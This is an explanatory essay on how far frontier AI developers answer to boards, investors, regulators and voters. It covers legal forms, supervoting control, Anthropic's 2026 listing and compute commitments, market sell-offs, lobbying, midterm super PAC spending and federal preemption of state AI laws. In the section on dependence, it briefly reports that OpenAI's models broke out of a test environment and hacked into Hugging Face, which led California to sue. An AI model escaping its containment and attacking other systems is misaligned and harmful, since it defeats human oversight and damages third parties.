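# Corporate accountability in the AI industry: concentrated investment and influence, outside scrutiny, and earlier corporate crises

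## What accountability requires of a company

Corporate accountability concerns who can make a company explain its conduct and who can make it bear consequences. In the AI industry, it centres on a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta, which owns Facebook; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which has absorbed his AI company xAI.

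If a chief executive wants to release a model that some staff think is unsafe, who outside management can demand the reasons, and who can stop the release? Stokel-Walker (2026) asked much the same question in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, and got only partial answers. At OpenAI, the chief executive or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can intervene. Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had seen nothing in the company's prospectus (the disclosure document a company files before selling shares to the public) that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such decisions. The board would still have its general authority over the company without such a requirement.

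### A definition and five questions

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. People often use "accountability" as loose praise for any institution that behaves well, and Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed his narrower definition as one that an investigator could check.

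Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens included them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never used, distinguishes giving an account from supplying information without commitment. He counted fines, forced resignations, ruinous publicity and vetoes over the actor's decisions as consequences. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

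Transparency alone does not make a company accountable, because a company can publish a long safety report without having to answer to any particular body for it. Consultation is also insufficient, because it collects opinions to inform a decision but does not oblige anyone to justify the result.

Bovens was writing about the public bodies of the European Union, which must account for their conduct because they exercise public authority. A company may have to do so because of a statute, its charter, a contract, or a voluntary promise. The definition still applies to companies because it describes a relationship, not a type of institution, and Bovens allowed for obligations that an actor imposes on itself, such as voluntary audits. This matters for AI developers because they have made many of their safety commitments voluntarily. A company that can withdraw its promise when the answers become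 embarrassing is under a much weaker obligation than one that a court can compel to answer.

Five questions follow from the definition, and they apply equally to a board, a regulator, an investor or an auditor:

1. Who may ask?
2. What must the company disclose?
3. Who checks what it discloses?
4. What can they impose?
5. Who can block the decision?

Whether anyone can check a company's account is a separate question because the account is technical. Bovens's forum can question whether the actor's report is adequate, but a judge or shareholder told that a model passed its safety tests has no practical way to challenge that claim unless someone independent has access to the model.

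Blocking gets its own question because it happens before a release. A fine imposed two years after a harmful release prevents harm only to the extent that management feared it in advance. Bovens takes that fear seriously, since actors who expect a bad verdict often adjust their conduct early. For him, a power to block is a borderline case, because he treats accountability as mainly retrospective and distinguishes it from control, the wider power to direct someone through orders, money or laws. A statute that banned a class of models would control the companies without requiring them to justify anything. But a committee that hears management's case for a release and then blocks it is acting as a forum, and its refusal is a consequence in Bovens's sense.

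An organisation usually answers to several forums at once, each with its own standard, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. Investors judge a release by whether it made money and whether the company had warned them of the risks. A state attorney general supervising a charity judges the release by whether it served the charitable purpose, and may find that it didn't even if investors are satisfied.

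Forums face a matching difficulty, the problem of many hands. A model passes through research, security, legal and product teams before release, and an outsider will struggle to work out who decided what. Bovens describes four ways a forum can respond: it can hold the organisation as a whole accountable, hold the person at the top accountable, hold every member accountable for everything the organisation did, or hold each person accountable for their own contribution. The first is the easiest because the forum doesn't have to identify individuals, but it can leave the people who made the decision without any consequences.

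### Legal forms and the duties of directors

How far the law answers the question about the unsafe model depends on what kind of body the company is.

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. Directors owe the corporation and its owners a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty, which means informing themselves properly before they decide and putting the corporation's interests ahead of their own. The board can demand management's reasons for releasing a model and can stop the release. Shareholders can vote directors out or sue them for a breach of duty, but they cannot ordinarily order management to hold a model back. Courts also give wide latitude to directors who decided in good faith on adequate information. A member of the public who fears the model has none of these powers and must turn to a regulator or,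 once harm has occurred, sue.

Because a charity has no shareholders, its directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to its purpose. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the state's conditions for OpenAI's restructuring, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe duties to the nonprofit itself, its mission and its public beneficiaries. A charity also has no owners to sue on its behalf, so the state supervises it. In California, the attorney general has primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, and so may ask questions that no outsider could ask an ordinary corporation.

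A public benefit corporation, or PBC, falls between these. It is a for-profit company, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the company's public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

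The public benefit corporation form gives directors legal cover to sacrifice profit for the company's stated purpose, but rarely compels them to. The duty to "balance" interests doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both chartered, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce that duty, so the people affected by a company's decisions cannot. OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security, where the memorandum commits the company's directors to consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, but describes the committee's role as a critical responsibility that the nonprofit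 kept.

Share structures complicate accountability because votes need not follow ownership. Suppose a founder holds 10% of a company's shares as supervoting stock, with ten votes each, while every other share carries one vote. The founder can cast 100 votes for every 90 that all the other shareholders can cast together, a majority of about 53%. At ten votes a share, anything over one-eleventh of the stock is enough for a majority. Anthropic's founders have a more extreme version, a single share with no claim on profits that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* pointed out that public investors cannot reach a majority however many shares they buy.

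When one holder or group elects most of the directors of a listed company, stock exchanges class it as a controlled company and exempt it from some independence rules. Nasdaq, for instance, normally expects independent directors to handle board nominations. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, on the nominating committee. A controlled company still owes investors the usual financial disclosure, but its management may have helped choose the board. That matters a good deal if the board is responsible for refusing a release.

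### Owners and the public

A company owes most of the duties above to its owners, and it can meet all of them while failing everyone else. It could warn investors about a model's risks, release the model, earn a large profit, and harm people who neither own its shares nor use its products. The investors would have had accurate information and a good return, but the injured people would have had no say beforehand and no forum in which to demand reasons. Conversely, a board that withholds a lucrative model may protect the public but cost its shareholders a great deal, and in an ordinary corporation those shareholders could fairly ask on whose behalf the directors were acting.

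Anthropic's amended prospectus filing reports an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute. Investors need that figure, and US securities law requires the company to disclose it. But Frazier could not find in the prospectus who has the final say over a dangerous model, which is what a worried outsider would most want to know. Private companies disclose even less. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed about OpenAI, said it was hard to judge how well such a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little.

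Lévesque doubts that legal form makes much difference in the end. She compares Alphabet (Google's parent and an ordinary corporation) with OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that all of them need so much capital that they resolve any tension between mission and money in favour of money. OpenAI does face this pressure. It has committed to spending about $750 billion on computing before 2030 and loses far more money than Anthropic, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Such pressure is a reason to expect directors to favour owners, but whether they always do so depends on what they decided in particular cases.

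OpenAI's *Our structure* argues that the company's form ensures that mission and commercial success "advance together", partly because the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake and grows richer as the business does. This works as long as the safe decision is also the profitable one. When a model is unsafe, it may not be, and the Foundation's stake then gives it a financial reason to let the release proceed.

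OpenAI's overlapping boards also pose a problem under Bovens's definition, because an actor and a forum have to be different parties. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the boards of the Foundation and the company were virtually identical. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. But directors who approve a plan on the company's board and then review it on the Foundation's board are largely giving an account to themselves. The clearest exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Both attend the company's board only as non-voting observers.

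### The main developers in December 2026

Two of the five companies went public in 2026, SpaceX in June and Anthropic on 19 November (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*, 2026). OpenAI has prepared to list but has not committed to doing so. In June it submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and left the timing open (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). By 4 December its chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer aiming for a listing that year, according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*.

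| Developer | Legal form | Controlling party | Listing status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove every director | Private; confidential draft prospectus submitted June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most directors; seven co-founders, with 50.1% of general votes | Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
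| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through supervoting stock | Alphabet trades on Nasdaq |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through supervoting stock | Nasdaq |
| SpaceX/xAI | Ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, through supervoting stock | Nasdaq, since June 2026 |

The size of an investor's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company and the OpenAI Foundation 26%, yet the Foundation alone appoints the directors. At Anthropic, Amazon holds close to 11% of the company and Alphabet nearly 10%, largely in non-voting shares.

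A company can also change its legal form. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024, before it became part of SpaceX. OpenAI would find the same step harder because it needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before approving the change.

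## How much investment and daily life now depends on a few AI companies

A regulator, shareholder or customer may have the power to act against an AI developer but hesitate because they would lose something too. How much they would lose depends on how much money and work is tied to the company.

### Where the money goes

Venture capital is money that investors put into private companies in exchange for shares. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) counted a record $330.9 billion of it worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion, together just over half. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter, 29% of the world total, according to figures KPMG (2026) published in July. Over the half-year, the three companies raised about 42% of all venture capital, while the number of deals fell in the second quarter to a level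 last seen in 2017.

CB Insights, a research company that counts deals differently, also found heavy concentration. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took about a third of CB Insights' $698.3 billion total for the first nine months of the year. Some of this is not traditional venture capital. Corporations took part in rounds worth $149.1 billion in the second quarter, and some of them sell chips or computing to the companies they fund, a practice known as circular investment.

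Public markets also depend heavily on the AI industry. Nvidia, which designs most of the industry's chips, was worth roughly $4 trillion in November 2026. A 1% move in its share price shifts the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, more than the same move in nearly any other stock, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*. AP also says the AI building boom is driving much of US economic growth, but gives no figure. The largest cloud companies do much of that building, partly because of their contracts with AI developers. Anthropic alone has promised to pay at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity.

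Daily use is harder to measure than investment. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year grew from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 within twelve months, and that about 250 of them pay at least $10 million. Customers that spend this much have probably built Claude into their work, but the figures don't measure how much of that work would stop without it.

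### Anthropic's listing and its computing commitments

When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, some of this exposure passed from private investors to the public. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised roughly $81 billion. This was the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock in a separate private sale. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* put the combined total at over $107 billion.

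The $2 trillion in that headline probably includes shares that employees and holders of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for stock) could still claim. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) valued the company at about $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, using the number of shares that would exist after the offering. The same share count gives roughly $1.5 trillion at the opening price of $111.50.

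Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers several times what it raised. Published totals differ because reporters worked from successive versions of the prospectus and counted different things:

- A confidential draft that Reuters saw in September put the spending at no less than $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.
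- A later confidential draft, which the *Wall Street Journal* saw, contained over $600 billion in commitments, with talks under way that could add $150 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* relayed those figures.
- The public filing of 26 October blacked out the total, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explained. The figures of around $800 billion are therefore outlets' own sums: up to $807 billion from MarketWatch, and roughly $800 billion from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. *Fortune* arrived at only $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.
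- The amended filings of November finally gave totals. One put data-centre commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and the amendment of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases.

The $900 billion is Anthropic's own figure, and the $800 billion is an outside estimate. Of the $900 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, more than twice Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

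### How dependence weakens accountability

Customers can penalize an AI company mainly by leaving. Many of Anthropic's customers pay only for what they use, so they often aren't locked in by a contract. But a company that has built software around one model has to adapt it to another, test it again and retrain its staff. There are also few alternatives, and they have financial ties to one another. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so a bank that dropped Claude for Google's Gemini in protest would be paying an Anthropic shareholder. Both companies and Microsoft also sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic.

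Leaving in protest might not hurt the company much either. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its computing power, so it could sell the capacity one customer gave up to another. Switching also punishes a company only for being worse than its rivals. If every leading developer releases models faster than it can test them, a customer who objects has no better developer to switch to.

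Savers in index funds have even less choice, because these funds buy every company in a published list, usually in proportion to size. Many Americans hold them through 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that employers offer. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that these funds would give savers exposure to Anthropic over time. Intropic, a firm that analyses index changes, estimated that by the end of 2026 index-tracking funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer. That is about 2% of the company, because Anthropic offered only a small share of its stock.

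Small investors usually show disapproval of a company by selling its stock, but a saver in an index fund can't do that without leaving the fund, which has to hold the stock for as long as the index includes it. Savers also have a financial reason to prefer lenient regulation, even if they want stricter rules for AI, because those rules could reduce their pensions.

Governments face a similar conflict over tax revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August report finding that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the money helped turn a multi-billion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. Investment reaches the budget through income tax on salaries and on employees' gains from selling shares. If the state did something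 that halved the value of those shares, it would lose some of that revenue.

California's fiscal dependence on the AI industry didn't stop the state from suing OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. But Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, and it is the governor and legislature who write the budget. The suit is weaker evidence of whether they would pass a law that made the industry smaller.

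The last difficulty is that a penalty for one company could spread to others, for example through supplier guarantees. In a $63 billion deal of October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy equipment from the chip designer Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the difference. With $40 billion outstanding, for example, the guaranteed amount is $29 billion, so if the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion.

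Broadcom's exposure could reach about $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, said that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei in October that the listing could also bring volatility and risk into the system.

### The market fall of November 2026

A fall in the stock market soon gave a rough indication of how far trouble in the industry spreads. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's listing, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% in its worst day since April 2025. The Nasdaq composite, which has more technology companies, fell 5.5%. AP attributed the fall to borrowing costs high enough to threaten data-centre construction, critics' view that AI shares were overpriced, and Democratic victories in the midterm elections two days earlier, which had raised the possibility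 that governments would force pauses in building. AMD, a chipmaker, lost 17.3%, and GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, lost 7.5%.

Ordinary shareholders therefore seem to have lost money merely because the whole industry might be restrained, although it is impossible to say how much of the fall came from politics rather than interest rates or high prices.

A week later, on 12 November, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after press reports about his personal conduct. The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that the board had met the day before to consider removing him. Nvidia's shares fell more than 12% in early trading, which put the company on course to lose about $500 billion in value and pulled the broader market down. But its rivals AMD and Broadcom rose, and Nvidia recovered to close 4.3% lower,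 according to Mint's *Nvidia’s leadership vacuum*. At the close, the company had lost less than $200 billion in value.

Investors worried mostly about Nvidia's role as a financier. The company had $164.5 billion in financial commitments, including an obligation capped at $105 billion on an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, according to *Investors worry the AI trade might lose Nvidia's largesse after Huang* (2026). Nvidia's customers could lose their funding if a new chief executive stopped offering such support. Shares in some of them, such as the data-centre company CoreWeave, fell that day.

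The slide continued after Anthropic's listing. By midday on 20 November, the S&P 500 was 10% below its October record and Anthropic's shares had fallen 10.7% on their second day of trading, according to Head Topics' *S&P 500 Falls 10% From Record as AI Stocks Lead Sell-Off*. Most stocks outside technology were rising. Prior (2026) reported in *Wall Street Enters Correction Territory* that the main indexes were down for a seventh straight day, their longest run of losses since February 2020.

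Action against the whole AI industry seems more likely to cause a wider crash than action against one company. Nearly everyone who owned an index fund lost money when investors thought governments might halt data-centre construction. When Nvidia lost its chief executive, its rivals gained and the company recovered most of its early loss within hours. None of these shocks was a penalty for unsafe conduct, and a developer whose collapse triggered tens of billions of dollars in guarantees could do much more damage. Still, a fine for one developer would not necessarily bring down the market.

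Huang's exit also showed that a company's size doesn't protect its chief executive from being removed. But he owned only about 3.6% of Nvidia and couldn't outvote his critics. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX have enough votes to replace a board that tried to remove them.

### The case for a few large companies

Defenders of concentration argue first that frontier AI needs scale. Anthropic tells investors that access to computing power is becoming the main constraint on AI development, so the company has to reserve capacity years ahead. Its accounts partly support this argument. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and less than a third on serving customers. If a regulator split Anthropic into five companies, each would have to repeat much of that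 research or make do with a fraction of it.

Some competitors have raised large sums that are still far smaller than OpenAI's $122 billion. The Chinese developer DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in the second quarter, and Moonshot AI of China and Mistral AI of France raised $3.5 billion each in the third, according to UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源*. The need for scale also does little to determine how a company is governed, since a developer can need enormous quantities of chips without giving its founders most of the votes or redacting its total commitments.

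Defenders can also point to fierce competition among the leading companies. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The cloud companies that fund Anthropic increasingly treat it as a rival and have declined to sell it all the computing power it wants. New investment has become slightly less concentrated too. Legal 500's *Q3 2026* (2026) reported that 27 companies shared about a third of the world's venture capital in the third quarter, roughly the proportion that OpenAI and Anthropic alone took over the nine months. KPMG likewise found that investors were looking beyond the companies that build general-purpose models, towards robotics, chips and energy.

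This competition lowers prices for customers, but it is less clearly good for safety, because a developer that delays a model to test it may lose business to one that doesn't. Amodei argued in September that the industry must improve its models more slowly, yet Anthropic released two more in November. His defence is that Anthropic has shown a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially. But if building carefully didn't put a company at a disadvantage, he would have less reason to ask the others to slow down too.

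One argument for concentration is that a few large companies are easier to supervise than many small ones. A regulator can learn how five developers work, compare their safety reports and question their chief executives, but with five hundred it would have to sample. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote by contrast that the safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed". But they were defending wide access to AI, and OpenAI still controls ChatGPT however many people use it.

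Having few companies probably makes it easier to ask questions and check the answers, but it also makes penalties harder to impose, and without a credible penalty a company has less reason to answer. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. When the office sued, it said OpenAI still hadn't answered its detailed questions about the attacks.

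## How AI companies influence the rules that bind them

An attorney general can enforce only existing laws, and AI companies spend heavily on shaping those laws. Some of this is ordinary politics, since legislators need to know how companies train a model before they can write sensible rules for it, and most of the people who know work for the companies. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues accept that industry participation is an important part of policymaking, but they use the term regulatory capture when an industry co-opts the rules so that they put private welfare ahead of the public's. Outsiders have difficulty distinguishing participation from capture, because a company will call a costly rule unworkable whether or not it is.

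### The channels

The most familiar channel is lobbying, in which a company's staff, a hired firm or a trade group presses officials for a decision. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance also did Huang a favour by pressing Nvidia's directors to reinstate him after he resigned in November. The board had said it didn't intend to bring him back, but after this pressure it reinstated him, 11 days after he left.

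Lobbying often fails, though. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and then asked the governor to veto it. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Advice to government is harder to trace. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI models on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI czar, raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The draft had asked developers to give the government access to new models 90 days before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June asked for 30 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026), and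 compliance is voluntary. Neither account shows that a company asked Sacks to object.

Companies and lobbying firms also hire people out of government, a practice known as the revolving door. A former official knows how decisions get made and whom to call, and an official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to offend the industry. BGR is a lobbying firm, and its commentary on the June order came from a managing director who used to be Vance's counsel. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) points out that France's former digital minister, Cédric O, became an adviser to the AI developer Mistral and a shareholder in it.

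Companies also gain influence by funding research, though this works more slowly. They pay for doctoral programmes and joint grants, and some academics draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Technology companies also sponsor FAccT, the computing conference on fairness and accountability that accepted Birhane and colleagues' paper. Researchers who depend on a company's money or computing power may avoid questions that would annoy it, even if the company doesn't dictate their results.

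Trade groups also produce their own research. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Finally, companies can offer a voluntary pledge in place of a law. A pledge is less of a burden because they can abandon it, and politicians who don't want to legislate can cite it as evidence of action. The White House Accord of September 2026 is the most important recent example.

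### What the FAccT study counted

Birhane and colleagues tried to catalogue these practices systematically. Seven experts met weekly for ten months, discussed news reports and the existing literature on capture, and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicting involvement, such as the revolving door
- market influence, such as setting technical standards without other affected groups
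- elusion of law, such as ignoring or misreading existing statutes
- influence over research and public discussion, such as funding academics or playing down risks

They then applied the list to 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around global AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two members of the team labelled each article separately and then settled their disagreements together.

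The team found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 79 in the first set and 170 in the second. It found none in 11 of the Reuters articles. Influence over public discussion and elusion of law came up most often. In 49 articles, someone also offered a justification, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15). The revolving door appeared in ten cases, six of them American. In four of the ten, the official held a stake in a company when they took public office.

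These numbers measure what journalists reported, which may differ a lot from what companies do. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, probably because of how the team chose the articles and how rarely reporters see lobbying. The labels also involved a good deal of judgement. Before discussing their labels, the two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

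The list also defines capture too broadly. A company that ignores copyright law breaks a rule without capturing anyone who enforces it. Birhane and colleagues say their results can't establish whether any mechanism changed a regulatory outcome. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than a count of news stories can support. The list is more useful as a guide to what to look for.

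### Money in the 2026 midterms

Election spending is better documented. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

The largest network on the industry's side, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules in place of state ones. Leading the Future (2026) reported in its official filing that it received $25.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 and held $51.1 million at the end of March. Four people had given it nearly all of the $75.5 million it had raised by then, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

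The main committee gives money to two others, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. Each got $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to fight state AI rules.

Public First, founded by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, backs candidates who want stricter oversight. Its filings reveal little about its funding. Public First (2026) reported receiving only $3.4 million in the second quarter. Most of the donations went instead to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, which had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).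 Such nonprofits don't have to name their donors as super PACs do, so the public can't see all of the funding behind this campaign for more openness from AI companies. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that doesn't have to name its donors.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gave these totals a few days after the election:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
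|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and would have won without it, so its higher success rate is not good evidence of influence. The contested races are more informative. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Think Big spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost in June. The win also cost Leading the Future a donation, because Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

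In the final weeks before the November election, the industry's supporters spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws. It also spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly survived a primary challenge.

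Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and an unknown candidate benefits more from advertising. The Intercept analyzed FEC records and found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. These amounts were small compared with the $445 million Elon Musk spent on the midterms.

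The money may have bought access, but it didn't reliably win politicians' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Still, its donors need less from Congress than Public First's do. A bill has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a few friendly senators can be enough to stop one.

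### Federal attempts to override state AI law

The two networks disagree most sharply about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Technology companies have pressed Congress for it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting requirements burden small businesses the most.

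Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. A second attempt to attach preemption to unrelated legislation also failed. Republicans then tried to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

Meanwhile, Trump tried to act without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but the Commerce Department's review of which laws were onerous had stalled by the spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

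In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. The proposal would let states keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in July with a draft statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law.

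This campaign has come closest to success in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The state may have had reasons besides the lawsuits for replacing the law.

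In Congress, a June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

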